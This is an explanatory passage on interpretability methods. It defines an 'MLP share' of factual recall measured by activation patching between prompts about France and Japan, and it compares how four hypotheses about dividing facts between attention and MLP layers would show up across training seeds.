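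The descriptor is the share of recall that returns when researchers patch the MLP layer. They run the network on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", and record D, the score for Paris minus the score for Tokyo. Then they copy the MLP's output from the France run into the Japan run and calculate

MLP share = (D after patching − D for Japan) / (D for France − D for Japan).

If D is 6 for France, −6 for Japan and 3 after patching, the MLP share is 9/12, or 75%. In a network this simple, without normalization layers, the scores are the sum of what attention and the MLP contribute, so attention's direct contribution accounts for the other 25%.

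Using scores instead of probabilities avoids the problem with accuracy. In this example, MLP shares of 40% and 60% would put the probability of Paris over Tokyo at 23% and 77% respectively, so a modest range of shares would look like a much wider split.

The share measures what the MLP contributes to the answer, which may differ from what it stores. If attention has already retrieved "Paris", the MLP might only amplify it. To check, researchers could remove the part of attention's output that favors Paris over Tokyo before the MLP receives it. If the MLP still favors Paris, it probably stores the fact itself. They should also repeat each measurement with several countries in place of Japan, and treat variation between the results as measurement noise.

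Each network then has 1,024 shares, one per fact, as well as an average. Both matter, because a network could store every fact in both places or divide the facts between them. The four pictures of a population predict different results:

| Picture | Average MLP share across seeds | Shares of individual facts | Training resumed from an average share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | One narrow peak, say at 80% | Similar in every network | Returns to 80% |
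| A few modes | Separate peaks, say at 10% and 90% | Mostly low in some networks and mostly high in others | Moves to 10% or 90% |
| Continuum | A wide range without separate peaks | Vary with the network's average | Stays near 50% |
| Hybrids that divide the facts | One narrow peak, say at 50% | Near 0% or 100%, with different facts in each place in different seeds | Average stays near 50%, but single facts move to one place or the other |

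Only the fact-by-fact comparison can distinguish the last row from a single mechanism with a share of 50%. If each network divides the facts at random, we will barely be able to predict the shares in one network from those in another.

Continuing training several times from the same checkpoint would show when the division between layers is settled. If whichever layer learns first takes over, runs continued from an early checkpoint should end up at both peaks, while runs continued from a later checkpoint should all end up at the same one. In that case, making the MLP wider would also put more networks in the upper peak. If the networks form a continuum, a wider MLP would instead raise the MLP's share in networks throughout the range.

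The same measurements would be harder to interpret in a pretrained language model. Because it has many layers with normalization between them, the contributions of attention and MLPs don't simply add up, and Choe and colleagues found that different tests can give conflicting results about which matters more. There are also too few seeds to rule out less common alternatives. If all ten Pythia models of one size had similar MLP shares, we could rule out only alternatives that appear in more than 26% of seeds, at 95% confidence.
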